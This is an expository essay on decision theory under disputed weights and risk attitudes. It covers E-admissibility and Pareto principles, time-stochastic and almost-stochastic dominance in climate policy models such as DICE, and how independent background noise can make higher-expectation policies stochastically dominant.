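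E-admissibility excludes C whether or not the coin toss is available. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) shows that adding a property of this kind, "mixingness", to a set of more basic axioms yields E-admissibility.

Someone who cares about equality in the final outcome may still prefer C, since the toss leaves one stakeholder with 10 and the other with nothing (if we treat these numbers as certain outcomes). But they would have to give up *ex ante* Pareto, which favours the toss.

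Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, work out when randomising helps in decisions such as lending and hiring. They describe each policy by the decision-maker's expected utility (for a bank, its expected profit) and a social planner's score for fairness between groups of applicants. The Pareto front consists of the pairs of these values that no available policy improves on. They assume that the stakeholders' utilities are averages over outcomes and that the fairness score has a regular curvature, and show that randomised policies enlarge the front exactly when the front of the non-random policies has the wrong curvature. A, B and C illustrate this if we plot the two stakeholders' utilities against each other, because C lies inside the straight line from A to B and randomising between A and B reaches the points on that line.

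Whether randomising helps depends on the planner's idea of fairness. An egalitarian planner wants a small gap between the groups' expected utilities. For this planner, randomising helps if the decision-maker's stakes are lopsided, meaning that it gains much more from a good approval than it loses from a bad one. If the gain and the loss are about equal, the random and non-random fronts coincide. A Rawlsian planner wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible, and randomising then helps only if the stakes are lopsided and the decision-maker's interests conflict with those of at least one group.

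Gupta and colleagues tested this on five datasets from lending, hiring and hospital care. They compared a fixed cut-off, which approves everyone above a certain score, with a rule that raises the chance of approval smoothly with the score. They measured each front by the share it covers of the rectangle between a poor reference point and an ideal point. With an egalitarian planner and the same rule for every group, randomising raised this share on held-out data from 0.26 to 0.48 for a synthetic credit dataset and from 0.01 to 0.30 for a real one, but left it at 0.16 for patients with sepsis. With a Rawlsian planner, randomising never changed the share by more than 0.02. Both fairness scores compare the groups' expected utilities, so an egalitarian planner of this kind would regard the coin toss between A and B as equal.

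### Narrowing the range

Suppose the members agree that $w$ lies between 0.45 and 0.55. A and B then score between 4.5 and 5.5, and each beats C throughout the range. All three rules exclude C, and the committee doesn't need a coin toss to justify excluding it. Moving from C to A is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves the second stakeholder worse off by 4. The committee can recommend the move only because it has agreed on roughly how to compare the two stakeholders. Even at $w = 0.45$, the first stakeholder's gain of 6 counts for 2.7, which outweighs the 2.2 that the second's loss of 4 counts for.

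Excluding C takes even less agreement. A beats C if every member accepts that $w$ is above 0.4, and B beats C if every member accepts that $w$ is below 0.6. Choosing between A and B is harder, because the members have to agree on which side of 0.5 the weight lies, and they may disagree about that.

As Troffaes explains, a policy excluded under maximality or E-admissibility stays excluded when the range of weights narrows. But choosing the policy with the highest minimum score can readmit an excluded policy. This rule selects C under the full range, but A or B, each with a minimum of 4.5, under the narrow one.

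### More stakeholders, more permissible policies

Adding stakeholders has the opposite effect. If every weighting is again admissible, one policy beats another only if it is a Pareto improvement. When a policy is undominated for a group and there are no ties, every rival is worse for at least one member. That member remains when others join, so the policy stays undominated. Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?* and identify the exception. If all the original members are indifferent between two policies, a newcomer can break the tie and make one of them dominated. This is rare in practice. In groups of nine, about 4 per cent of the options that were undominated for two members were dominated for the whole group, compared with 0.07 per cent of those that were undominated for eight members.

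The same reasoning applies when a planner adds candidate utility functions for an existing stakeholder, since a rival policy must do at least as well on each new function to dominate. It also applies to adding criteria. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives an example in which a Lincoln is worse than another car on every criterion but becomes undominated when the buyer adds a new criterion. Adding policies is different because a new policy can dominate an old one, as the coin toss dominates C.

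The set can grow quickly. If $n$ people rank $m$ options independently and every ranking is equally likely, the expected number of undominated options, according to a formula that Barry O'Neill published in 1981, is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} (-1)^i \binom{m}{i}\frac{1}{i^{\,n-1}}.$$

With ten options, this comes to 2.9 for two people, 8.1 for five and 9.9 for ten. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, found the same pattern in simulations with 1,024 options, each made up of ten yes-or-no decisions. Fewer than 5 per cent of the options were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99 per cent with twenty. The share rises because one option dominates another only if it is better on every objective. For two randomly chosen options and $m$ independent objectives, the chance that one dominates the other is $1/2^{m-1}$,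 or one in 1,024 for eleven objectives.

Real preferences are not independent, which helps dominance rule out more options. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues looked at people's preferences over sushi, university courses, books, films, holidays, parties and conference plans. The undominated share rose with the size of the group, but more slowly than O'Neill's formula predicts in every case except the conference plans. The growth was slower because some options are popular with almost everyone and others with almost no one.

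### Does a permissive rule still guide choice?

A rule that permits 99 per cent of the options barely narrows the committee's choice. One response is to find out more, which the textbook describes as the usual practice. The decision-maker works interactively, assessing trade-offs and tightening the limits on each objective until few options remain. This works well if the committee is uncertain what stakeholders want, because it can ask them. It works less well for a dispute about weights, since there may be nothing to find out.

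A commenter in the online discussion *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that the planner should at least begin with the most plausible candidate functions. Adding less plausible ones can only remove strict preferences, so a wider set never gives guidance that the narrower one lacks. This is correct, but the planner still has to decide which functions are the most plausible. If the committee members disagree about that, they still have no agreed set of functions to start from.

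The committee can also apply a second rule to the policies that the first one permits. Levi's own theory applies E-admissibility first and then other considerations, such as security, which favours options with a better worst case. If the coin toss is available, the committee would choose it from the E-admissible options for its security, because it always scores 5. If the coin toss isn't available, A and B are the only E-admissible policies, and both have a worst case of 0, so security doesn't favour either. The order of the rules matters here, because a committee that looked only at the worst case would choose C, which E-admissibility excludes.

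A more modest second step is to shorten the list. People can't compare thousands of undominated options, so *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) uses methods from elections with several winners to choose a short list meant to represent the options it leaves out. The objectives act as voters only to measure how similar two options are. The committee still has to make the final choice, but it can see the main trade-offs.

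Finally, the committee can keep the status quo unless some policy beats it at every admissible weight. Schervish and colleagues show that bets which each pass this test against not betting can't add up to a certain loss. For a committee, this means that if several changes each pass the test and their effects simply add up, together they can't leave every stakeholder worse off. But the committee's choice depends heavily on the status quo. If C is the status quo and the coin toss isn't available, C stays in place although it is never the best policy. If A is the status quo and all weights are admissible, nothing can displace it, not even the coin toss. The second stakeholder is then left with 0, because a rule meant to be neutral between the stakeholders protects the one who was ahead at the start.

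### When the stakeholders are undecided too

So far, each stakeholder has had a single utility function. A stakeholder who is unsure of their own preferences may instead have a set of utility functions, and find one prospect at least as good as another only if every function in the set ranks it at least as high. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, work out what the Pareto principle implies in this case. Their version requires that if everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, the planner does too. The planner may also have a set of utility functions.

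A looser version of Harsanyi's weighted sum still holds. Every utility function in the planner's set must be a weighted sum, with non-negative weights, of one function from each stakeholder's set. This requires a technical condition, which holds if, for example, each set consists of finitely many functions and their averages. The committee choosing between A, B and C is an example of such a planner. Each stakeholder has one function, but the committee has one for every admissible weight, so it may be unable to rank two policies that every stakeholder can rank.

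The planner may also be able to rank policies that the stakeholders cannot. Take policies X and Z from the first section, where Z is better than X exactly when the middling outcome is worth more than 0.8. Suppose two stakeholders each know only that this outcome is worth between 0.7 and 0.9 to them. Neither can rank X and Z, but the Pareto principle still allows the planner to use 0.7 for both and declare X better.

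The weight a person gets can also depend on which utilities they are assumed to have. In one of Danan and colleagues' examples, the planner gives the second person a weight of 1/4 under one reading of that person's preferences and 3/4 under another, and does not allow the two weights to be swapped. So a committee can't always settle what people want and then decide separately how much each person counts.

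Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, point out that the Pareto principle has no force when some people prefer one policy and the rest reserve judgment. They propose a companion principle, Pareto*, under which the planner must not judge one prospect at least as good as another if no stakeholder does. In the example, neither stakeholder finds X at least as good as Z, or Z at least as good as X, so the planner must leave the two unranked and may not rank them by choosing 0.7.

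Kurata and Nakamura assume that there are two outcomes which everyone ranks the same way on all their utility functions, as with the good and bad outcomes here. They prove that Pareto* then holds exactly when, for every way of picking one function from each stakeholder's set, the planner's set contains some weighted sum of those functions. This theorem restricts which functions the planner may leave out of the set, while Danan and colleagues' theorem restricts which ones the planner may include. If all the stakeholders have the same set of functions, the two principles together require the planner to have that set too, apart from differences in zero and unit.

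Pareto* prevents the planner from resolving people's doubts for them, but it doesn't help the planner choose weights. If each stakeholder has only one utility function, there is only one combination to cover, and a single weighted sum covers it whatever the weights are. Some weights may even be zero. A planner who copies the first stakeholder's preferences, doubts included, satisfies both principles.

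## Climate policy under disputed attitudes to time and risk

Cutting carbon emissions costs money now, and most of the benefit goes to people who will live a century or more from now. The size of that benefit is very uncertain. A planner maximising expected utility must therefore decide how much weight to give future utility relative to present utility, and how steeply the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists have argued about both since the early 1990s.

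The usual model multiplies utility in year $t$ by $1/(1+\delta)^t$, where $\delta$ is the utility discount rate. Dietz and Matei (2016), in *Spaces for Agreement*, trace the dispute to William Cline, who set the rate at 0 per cent on ethical grounds, and William Nordhaus, who set it at 3 per cent based on market returns on investment. The Stern Review (2007), a report for the British government, used 0.1 per cent and recommended aggressive cuts in emissions. At 3 per cent, utility a century from now counts for about 5 per cent as much as utility today, and at 0.1 per cent it counts for about 90 per cent as much. The discount rate determines how much each generation's utility counts, just as the committee's weights in the previous section did for each stakeholder.

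The utility function is also disputed. Most models use one in which an extra unit of consumption is worth $c^{-\eta}$ to someone who consumes $c$. A higher $\eta$ means more aversion to both risk and inequality between generations. *Is there space for agreement on climate change?* (Dietz and Matei, 2013) found support for values from 0.5 to 4. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar keeps about 70 per cent of its value to them if $\eta$ is 0.5, but only about 6 per cent if $\eta$ is 4.

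Dietz and Matei expect reasonable people to keep disagreeing about time and risk, so they ask whether some emissions policies are better for every planner whose preferences fall within wide classes.

### Dominance over time and risk

Each planner in their framework has a discount function $v$ and a utility function $u$, and ranks policies by total discounted expected utility,

$$\int_0^T v(t)\,E[u(x_t)]\,dt,$$

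where $x_t$ is consumption in year $t$ and $T$ is the last year considered. The widest class of discount functions, $V_1$, contains all those that are positive and always falling. It includes every constant positive rate, as well as "hyperbolic" discounting, in which the rate itself declines over time. Cline's zero rate is a limiting case. The widest class of utility functions, $U_1$, requires only that more consumption is never worse. A narrower class, $U_2$, leaves out planners who seek risk.

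Let $F(z,s)$ be the chance that consumption in year $s$ is $z$ or less under policy X, and let $G(z,s)$ be the same chance under policy Y. X has first-order time-stochastic dominance over Y if

$$D(z,t)=\int_0^t \big[G(z,s)-F(z,s)\big]\,ds \;\ge\; 0$$

for every consumption level $z$ and every year $t$, with strict inequality somewhere. In words, pick any consumption level and any cut-off date. X must give at least as many expected years above that level before that date as Y does. Dietz and Matei prove that this holds exactly when X is at least as good as Y for every planner in $V_1$ and $U_1$.

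Suppose a simple planner counts all years before $t$ equally, ignores later years, and cares only whether consumption is above $z$. This planner ranks policies by the expected number of years before $t$ in which consumption is above $z$. Any falling discount function is a weighted mixture of such cut-offs, and any increasing utility function is a weighted mixture of such thresholds. So if the simple planners for every $t$ and $z$ agree on which policy is better, every planner with a falling discount function and an increasing utility function agrees too.

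The condition is very hard for climate policies to meet because the cut-off can come right at the start. A policy that lowers consumption in the first years therefore cannot dominate, however large its later gains.

### Almost stochastic dominance

Ordinary stochastic dominance is fragile in the same way. Dietz and Matei illustrate this with an example from Moshe Levy's *Almost Stochastic Dominance and stocks for the long run* (2009). One option pays $1 for sure. The other has a 99 per cent chance of paying $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of paying $0.50. Almost anyone would take the gamble, but it does not dominate, because it has a lower chance of paying at least $1. Someone whose utility equals the payout in dollars up to $1 and then stays flat gets an expected utility of 1 from the sure dollar and 0.995 from the gamble. Restricting the rule to risk-averse people doesn't help, since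 this person is risk-averse.

The violation is tiny if we measure it by area. Between $0.50 and $1, the gamble's cumulative distribution function lies 0.01 above the sure dollar's, an area of 0.005. Between $1 and $1 million, it lies 0.99 below, an area of about 990,000. The violating area is about five billionths of the total area between the two functions.

Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, turned this ratio into a decision rule. If $S$ is the set of outcomes at which $F$ lies above $G$, the prospect with distribution $F$ almost dominates the other at level $\varepsilon$, for some $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, when

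$$\int_S [F(x)-G(x)]\,dx \;\le\; \varepsilon \int |F(x)-G(x)|\,dx.$$

They prove that this is equivalent to agreement among all utility functions whose steepest slope is at most $1/\varepsilon - 1$ times their shallowest slope. The difference in expected utility between two prospects is the area between their distributions, weighted by the slope of the utility function at each point. In the worst case, the slope is steepest over the violating area and shallowest over the rest. The favoured prospect still has at least as high an expected utility if the ratio of the steepest slope to the shallowest is no larger than the ratio of the remaining area to the violating area, which is about 198 million in the example. As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.5, the class shrinks towards straight-line utility functions, and as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, it grows towards all increasing functions.

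The rule excludes the function that goes flat at $1, since its shallowest slope is zero. It also excludes some functions that economists often use. Leshno and Levy point out that one of these is logarithmic utility when payoffs can be arbitrarily close to zero, because the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as the payoff approaches zero. In their version of the gamble, the bad outcome is $0 instead of $0.50. The violating area is still only about ten billionths of the total, yet a person with logarithmic utility for the payoff alone would take the sure dollar. Logarithmic utility corresponds to $\eta = 1$, well within the range that climate economists defend.

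Leshno and Levy also gave a version for risk-averse people, which limits how much the curvature of the utility function may vary. In *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, Tzeng, Huang and Shih gave a counterexample to the theorem behind this version and corrected the definition. The counterexample does not affect the first-order version.

### The climate experiment

Dietz and Matei extend the idea to time. Their violation measure, $\gamma$, is the share of the total volume between the two policies, over all consumption levels and years, where $D(z,t)$ is negative. In the corresponding class, the product of the slopes $-v'(t)$ and $u'(z)$ may be at most $1/\gamma - 1$ times its smallest value. A separate limit applies to the utility function in the final year.

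Dietz and Matei apply this to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate, in which production causes emissions, emissions cause warming and warming reduces output. The standard model has fixed parameters, but they use a version in which eight are random: initial productivity growth, long-run population, the rate at which the economy becomes less carbon-intensive, the total stock of fossil fuels, the price of a technology that can replace those fuels entirely, the speed at which the ocean absorbs carbon, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the damage from extreme warming.

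The last of these is the most speculative. With Nordhaus's damage function, 5°C of warming costs 6 per cent of output. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a much steeper function, which gives a loss of about 25 per cent in the model's formula. Dietz and Matei place Nordhaus's function three standard deviations below their mean and Weitzman's three above it. They say there is essentially no empirical evidence about damage at such temperatures.

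Five of the six policies keep the expected concentration of carbon dioxide below a ceiling of between 450 and 650 parts per million, at the lowest expected cost. The sixth is business as usual. Each policy sets a schedule of cuts at the outset and does not change it in response to later information. Running the model a thousand times for each policy gives a distribution of consumption per person in each period.

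None of the five ceilings exactly dominates business as usual, even among risk-averse planners. But the violations are small:

| Ceiling (parts per million) | Violation, any attitude to risk | Violation, risk-averse planners |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | 0.009% | 0.002% |
| 600 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 550 | 0.092% | 0.231% |
| 500 | 0.188% | 0.605% |
| 450 | 0.388% | 1.363% |

When Dietz and Matei compare the ceilings in pairs, the stricter one almost dominates the looser one every time, with violations between 0.3 and 3.7 per cent. They conclude that almost all decision-makers would favour deep cuts, the only exceptions being people with extreme combinations of time and risk preferences.

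The violations have two causes. Emissions cuts reduce consumption in the early years, before they have prevented much damage. Even mild cuts also cost more than they save if productivity grows very slowly, because the economy then emits little. Initial growth is normally distributed with a mean of 0.92 per cent a year and a standard deviation of 0.4, so it is negative in about one run in a hundred. People are poorest in these runs, so risk aversion does not remove the problem.

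The violations look small mainly because the total volume is so large. In a few runs, the climate is very sensitive and damage rises steeply, so emissions cuts raise consumption enormously in later centuries. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the part of the damage function for which there is hardly any evidence. As Dietz and Matei acknowledge, their method avoids specific assumptions about preferences but not about the model.

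The theorem concerns consumption in each year, but in the calculation Dietz and Matei add up each run's consumption to date and compare the distributions of these running totals. The two tests can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy gives consumption of 2 now and 0 later, and another gives 1 in both periods. The running totals are 2 and 2 for the first policy and 1 and 2 for the second, so the first ranks higher on this test. But a patient planner who cares about avoiding poverty would choose the second.

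This happens in the first worked example in Dietz and Matei's paper. X has better running totals than Y at every date, but over the first three periods Y's payoff exceeds −2 in an average of 1.5 periods, compared with 1.25 for X. Some planners in the class therefore prefer Y. It is unclear how much the violations in the climate experiment would change if the calculation matched the theorem. This mismatch makes no difference for planners with linear utility, since they need only the expected running totals.

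### Whose preferences are extreme?

How much a violation of 0.388 per cent matters depends on which planners it excludes. Pottier (2015), in *Time-Stochastic Dominance and iso-elastic discounted utility functions*, works out which combinations of a constant discount rate and a constant $\eta$ belong to Dietz and Matei's classes, which puts those classes back into the terms of the original debate.

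The simplest case is a planner with straight-line utility ($\eta = 0$) and discount function $e^{-rt}$. The slope of this discount function is $e^{rT}$ times as steep at the start as in the last year, so the planner belongs to the class only if

$$e^{rT} \le \frac{1}{\gamma} - 1.$$

For the 450 ceiling, the right-hand side is about 257. The model runs from 2005 to 2395, and Dietz and Matei optimise the cuts only up to 2245. The highest discount rate that satisfies the condition depends on which of these years ends the comparison:

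| Ceiling, against business as usual | Highest rate, to 2395 | Highest rate, to 2245 |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 600 | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 550 | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| 500 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 450 | 1.4% | 2.3% |

Nordhaus's discount rate of 3 per cent is too high for the 450 ceiling on either horizon, and too high for all five ceilings if the comparison runs to 2395. The class that Dietz and Matei describe as almost everyone therefore excludes one of the two main parties to the dispute. The comparison between the 450 and 500 ceilings excludes even more planners, because its violation of 3.7 per cent limits the discount rate to about 0.8 per cent on the longer horizon and 1.4 per cent on the shorter one.

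These limits are generous, because any curvature in the utility function uses up part of the permitted ratio. Dietz and Matei needed specific preferences to construct their policies, and they chose a discount rate of 1.5 per cent and an $\eta$ of 2 as representative. On the longer horizon, this discount rate alone excludes a planner with these preferences from the class for the 450 ceiling. On the shorter horizon, the planner would belong only if the highest consumption per person in any run and year were less than 2.7 times the lowest, which is hard to believe over more than two centuries of economic growth.

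Almost dominance guarantees agreement only among planners inside the class, though a planner outside it may still prefer the cuts. The small violation is therefore no evidence that Nordhaus's preferences favour a 450 ceiling, but the result doesn't show that they favour business as usual either.

Dietz and Matei concede that researchers lack the data to say with confidence which preferences are extreme, but argue that this is a minor worry because their violations are small. The table suggests that the worry is more serious, because ordinary discount rates produce enormous ratios between early and late weights over centuries, so even a small violation can exclude those rates. With an infinite horizon, no constant positive discount rate would qualify.

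Experiments could help to set the limit. Leshno and Levy propose raising the top prize of a gamble until, say, 95 per cent of people choose it, then calculating the violation at that prize. Dietz and Matei describe a laboratory study that counts preferences as extreme only if they fall outside the range of all the participants' choices. This is a reasonable way to study attitudes to gambles, but people's choices between lotteries reveal little about how much future generations should count, and Cline chose his discount rate on ethical grounds. A planner who calls a 3 per cent rate extreme takes a side in the dispute the method was meant to avoid. But the planner has to defend only a limit, which is a coarser judgement than choosing an exact rate.

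The same difficulty arises in investment research. Leshno and Levy compare imaginary stocks and bonds, and find that the violation falls from 9.5 per cent after one year to about half a millionth after 50. They take this to support the common advice to hold more stocks over long periods. However, an investor with a constant $\eta$ who prefers bonds for one year also prefers them for 50. Ignoring such investors seems safe in their example, where this preference requires an $\eta$ of about 87, but it is less safe with realistic returns. Moshe Levy (2019), in *Stocks for the log-run and constant relative risk aversion preferences*, objects that almost dominance leaves out the whole family of constant-$\eta$ preferences, and finds that stocks are better for all such investors with an $\eta$ below 3.9. Dietz and Matei report a range of values from the climate debate that goes up to 4.

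A rare but very large outcome can also prevent a ranking. In *Hurricanes, climate change, and social welfare*, Spencer and Strobl used stochastic dominance to examine whether climate change's effect on hurricanes will leave Caribbean islands worse off. They simulated storm damage under current and future conditions with four climate models. Extreme storms made the distributions so uncertain that Spencer and Strobl could not conclude that the region would be worse off. They thought the answer probably depends on how well the islands adapt.

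## Adding up the fortunes of several people

The climate studies above use consumption per person, so they can't show one person's good luck making up for another's bad luck. When a planner adds up several people's utilities, this offsetting can remove a dominance relation. A commenter on the online post *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* gives an example. A fair coin sets $I$ to 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Under policy 1, two people each get a utility of $I$. Under policy 2, the second person still gets $I$, but the first gets $0.5(1-I)$, which is 0 on heads and 0.5 on tails.

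| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, first person | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Policy 1, second person | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Policy 1, total | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy 2, first person | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Policy 2, second person | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Policy 2, total | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Policy 1 dominates for the first person, who gets an even chance of 1 rather than 0.5, and the choice makes no difference to the second person. Both person-by-person dominance and *ex ante* Pareto therefore favour policy 1. But neither policy's total dominates the other's. Policy 2 guarantees a total of at least 0.5, which policy 1 reaches only half the time, while only policy 1 can reach 2. A planner who maximises the expected cube of the total prefers policy 1, by 4 to 0.56, while one who maximises the expected cube root prefers policy 2, by 0.90 to 0.63.

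In the similar conflict in the first section, the policies changed both people's prospects. Here the choice affects only one person, who does better under policy 1, but the cautious planner overrides that person because of how somebody else fares in the coin toss.

The conflict comes from the correlation between the two people's fortunes. Under policy 1 they win and lose together, while under policy 2 the first person gets something exactly when the second gets nothing. If the second person's utility depended on a separate coin toss, policy 1's total would dominate policy 2's. Policy 1 would give totals of 0, 1 and 2 with chances of 25, 50 and 25 per cent, and policy 2 would give 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with a 25 per cent chance each.

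If one policy improves everyone's prospect, its total also dominates whenever both policies link the two people's outcomes in the same way, even if those outcomes aren't independent. For example, if policy 2 paid the first person's 0.5 on heads, that person's prospect would be the same as before, but policy 1's total of 0 or 2 would dominate policy 2's total of 0 or 1.5. To prove the general case, we can rank each person's outcomes from worst to best. The better policy gives each person at least as much at every rank, so every combination of ranks gives at least as large a total. Because the link is the same, each combination has the same probability under both policies. Checking that the link is the same requires the joint distribution of outcomes, which the tests in the next section use directly.

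### A worse policy that the rule permits

The same commenter adds a third person and a third policy:

| Policy | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $I$ | $I$ | 0 | 0 or 2 |
| B | $I$ | $I$ | $I$ | 0 or 3 |
| C | $0.5(1-I)$ | $I$ | 0 | 0.5 or 1 |

Suppose the planner's only rule is to avoid any policy whose total is dominated by another's. B's total dominates A's, so the rule forbids A. Neither A's total nor B's dominates C's, so the rule permits C. Yet A is a Pareto improvement on C, since it is better for the first person and the same for the others. The planner can still avoid C, because the rule also permits B, which is even better than A.

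With infinitely many policies, the rule can force the planner to choose the worst one. Suppose we replace A and B with a list of policies that give the first two people $I$ and the third $(1-1/n)I$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ Each policy's total dominates the previous one's, so the rule forbids them all and leaves only C, although every policy on the list is a Pareto improvement on C. The commenter would allow dominated options in such cases. A planner who maximises the expected total also has no best option here, since the expected totals rise towards 1.5 without reaching it, but that planner would never choose C.

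### Why the two tests don't contradict each other

Although the two tests can disagree about whether to rank a pair of policies, they never rank it in opposite directions if all expectations are finite. Let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the totals under two policies, and suppose that *ex ante* Pareto favours policy 1. Then

$$E[T_1]-E[T_2]=\sum_i \big(E[u_i \mid \text{policy 1}]-E[u_i \mid \text{policy 2}]\big) > 0.$$

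This holds regardless of the correlations, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If $T_2$ dominated $T_1$, the ladder argument from the first section would imply that $E[T_2]$ is larger than $E[T_1]$, which is impossible.

A planner can therefore use both tests and exclude any policy that another available policy beats on either one. Among A, B and C, this leaves only B. A policy that beats another on either test has a higher expected total, so the tests can't rank policies in a cycle, and on a finite list the policy with the highest expected total is never excluded.

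The proof fails when expectations are infinite. Let $n$ be the number of tosses a fair coin takes to land heads. Policy 1 gives each of two people $2^n - 0.5$. Under policy 2, an extra coin toss decides which of them gets $2^{n+1}-1$ and which gets 1.

| | Chance 1/2 | Chance 1/4 | Chance 1/8 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person, policy 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | … |
| Each person, policy 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | … |
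| Total, policy 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | … |
| Total, policy 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

Policy 1 dominates for each person, but policy 2's total is larger by 1 however the coins land. This example is a slight variant of a construction that Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, credits to Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues. Zach Goodsell applied the construction to population ethics in 2021.

### Uncertainty about everyone else

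In the coin example, the second person's luck eliminated a dominance relation. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that uncertainty about people whom the choice doesn't affect can also create one. Suppose a planner cares about the total value in the world, which is the payoff of the chosen policy plus the value of everything else, called the background. The planner is unsure of the background value, and Tarsney assumes that it is statistically independent of both the choice and the policy's payoff.

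Take a gamble that saves two lives or costs one, with equal chances. Its expected payoff is half a life, but it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it might turn out worse. Now add the background, $B$, and pick any total $x$. The gamble helps to reach $x$ if it succeeds and the background is short of $x$ by no more than 2. It spoils things if it fails and the background is above $x$ by less than 1. Since success and failure are equally likely, the gamble dominates if, for every $x$,

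$$P(x-2 \le B < x) > P(x \le B < x+1).$$

The interval on the left is twice as wide as the one on the right, so the inequality holds everywhere if the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of 3. A widely spread background can satisfy this condition even far from its centre if its tails are thick enough. Exponential tails, which shrink by a fixed factor per unit, are just thick enough. The tails of a normal distribution are too thin because they shrink by a larger factor with every step outwards.

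Tarsney's sufficient condition generalises this reasoning. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the chance that policy 1's own payoff reaches $x$, minus the same chance for policy 2. Let $\Delta^+$ be the size of this difference where it is positive and $\Delta^-$ its size where it is negative. Policy 1 dominates once the background is included if

$$\frac{\int \Delta^+(x)\,dx}{\int \Delta^-(x)\,dx} > r,$$

where $r$ is the largest ratio between the background's densities at two points no further apart than the best and worst payoffs. For the gamble, the two areas are 1 and 0.5. Leshno and Levy's almost dominance depends on the same ratio of areas, but it limits how much the slope of the utility function can vary, while Tarsney's condition limits how much the background density can vary.

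If the tails are exponential or thicker, we can bring $r$ as close to 1 as we like by stretching the background. The ratio on the left is above 1 whenever policy 1 has the higher expected payoff. So with a wide enough background, any policy with a higher expected payoff dominates.

This also settles the disagreement over the coin. The difference between the two totals' cumulative distributions has a positive area of 0.5 and a negative area of 0.25, over a range of 2. If the planner is also unsure about the welfare of many other people, and the probability density of their total welfare changes by less than a factor of two over any distance of 2, policy 1's total dominates after all.

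### The theorem on independent noise

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz reached a similar result independently. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2019), they prove that for any two gambles $X$ and $Y$ with finite expectations, some independent noise $Z$ makes $X+Z$ dominate $Y+Z$ exactly when $E[X] > E[Y]$. Adding more independent noise preserves the dominance. If the gambles also have finite moments, such as variances, adding the same noise to each can rank a finite list of them by expected value. Every Pareto improvement raises the expected total, so with enough of the right noise, every Pareto improvement also dominates on the total.

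The noise doesn't have to be enormous. Pomatto and colleagues describe a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10, for an average gain of $1. Taking the bet dominates refusing it once they add noise with a standard deviation of $3,525, an amount they consider plausible for someone who faces possible unemployment or changes in house prices. The noise comes from a normal distribution 99 per cent of the time, and the remaining 1 per cent supplies the thick tails.

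Normal noise alone would not produce dominance. Someone with the utility function $-e^{-tx}$ is more averse to risk the larger $t$ is. Independent noise $Z$ multiplies this person's expected utility from both accepting and refusing the bet by the same number, $E[e^{-tZ}]$. If this number is finite, as it is for normal noise, the noise can't change the person's choice. A person with a large enough $t$ refuses the bet, so noise can produce dominance only if its tails are thick enough to make $E[e^{-tZ}]$ infinite for such people.

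Bounded background noise may not make a risky policy dominate a safe one, which matters for planners with a limited set of stakeholders. If a council cares only about its own residents, and each resident's utility lies between fixed limits, the background noise is bounded. The worst possible total utility may then be lower under the risky policy than under the safe one. If so, the risky policy cannot dominate, however uncertain the council is about its residents' lives.

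Pomatto and colleagues also show how a planner could deliberately add noise. Suppose a scheme allocates goods and charges payments based on what people report, and reporting honestly is strictly best for people who care only about their average gain. The planner can make honesty best for every attitude to risk by adding a suitable random amount to each payment, without changing the allocation or the expected revenue. People who dislike risk may then need compensation for taking part.

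### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Tarsney uses a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and exponential tails, to illustrate how much background uncertainty matters. The background has a 95 per cent chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre. A policy has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a chance $p$ of saving either 2 or 2,000 lives, and otherwise has no effect.

| Lives saved if it succeeds | $p$ needed for a positive expected payoff | $p$ needed to dominate doing nothing |
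|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

With the modest prize, dominance is almost as demanding as expected value, but with the large prize it is much less demanding. If $p$ is 0.1 per cent, dominance still permits the planner to refuse the policy, even though it saves 1.5 lives on average.

Raising the prize further makes almost no difference. Let $x$ be a very low total, far out in the background's lower tail. A success can lift the total to $x$ only if the background is below $x$, so however large the prize, it raises the chance of reaching $x$ by at most $p$ times the chance that the background is below $x$. A failure pulls the total below $x$ if the background is less than one life above $x$. In this tail, the background is in that range 0.60 per cent as often as it is below $x$, and failure happens half the time. So $p$ must be at least 0.30 per cent, even for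 an infinite prize.

Tarsney's necessary condition states the general limit. If $\beta$ is the background's density, policy 1 can dominate only if

$$\max_x \Delta(x) > \max_x \int \Delta^-(x-y)\,\beta(y)\,dy.$$

The left side is the largest amount by which policy 1's chance of reaching a given payoff exceeds the other policy's. The right side is the most that policy 1's shortfalls can reduce the chance of reaching any given total. If policy 1's whole advantage comes from a vast payoff with probability $p$, the left side is at most $p$, so when $p$ is below the right side, no payoff is large enough to satisfy the inequality. Spreading the background more widely lowers the right side, but never to zero.

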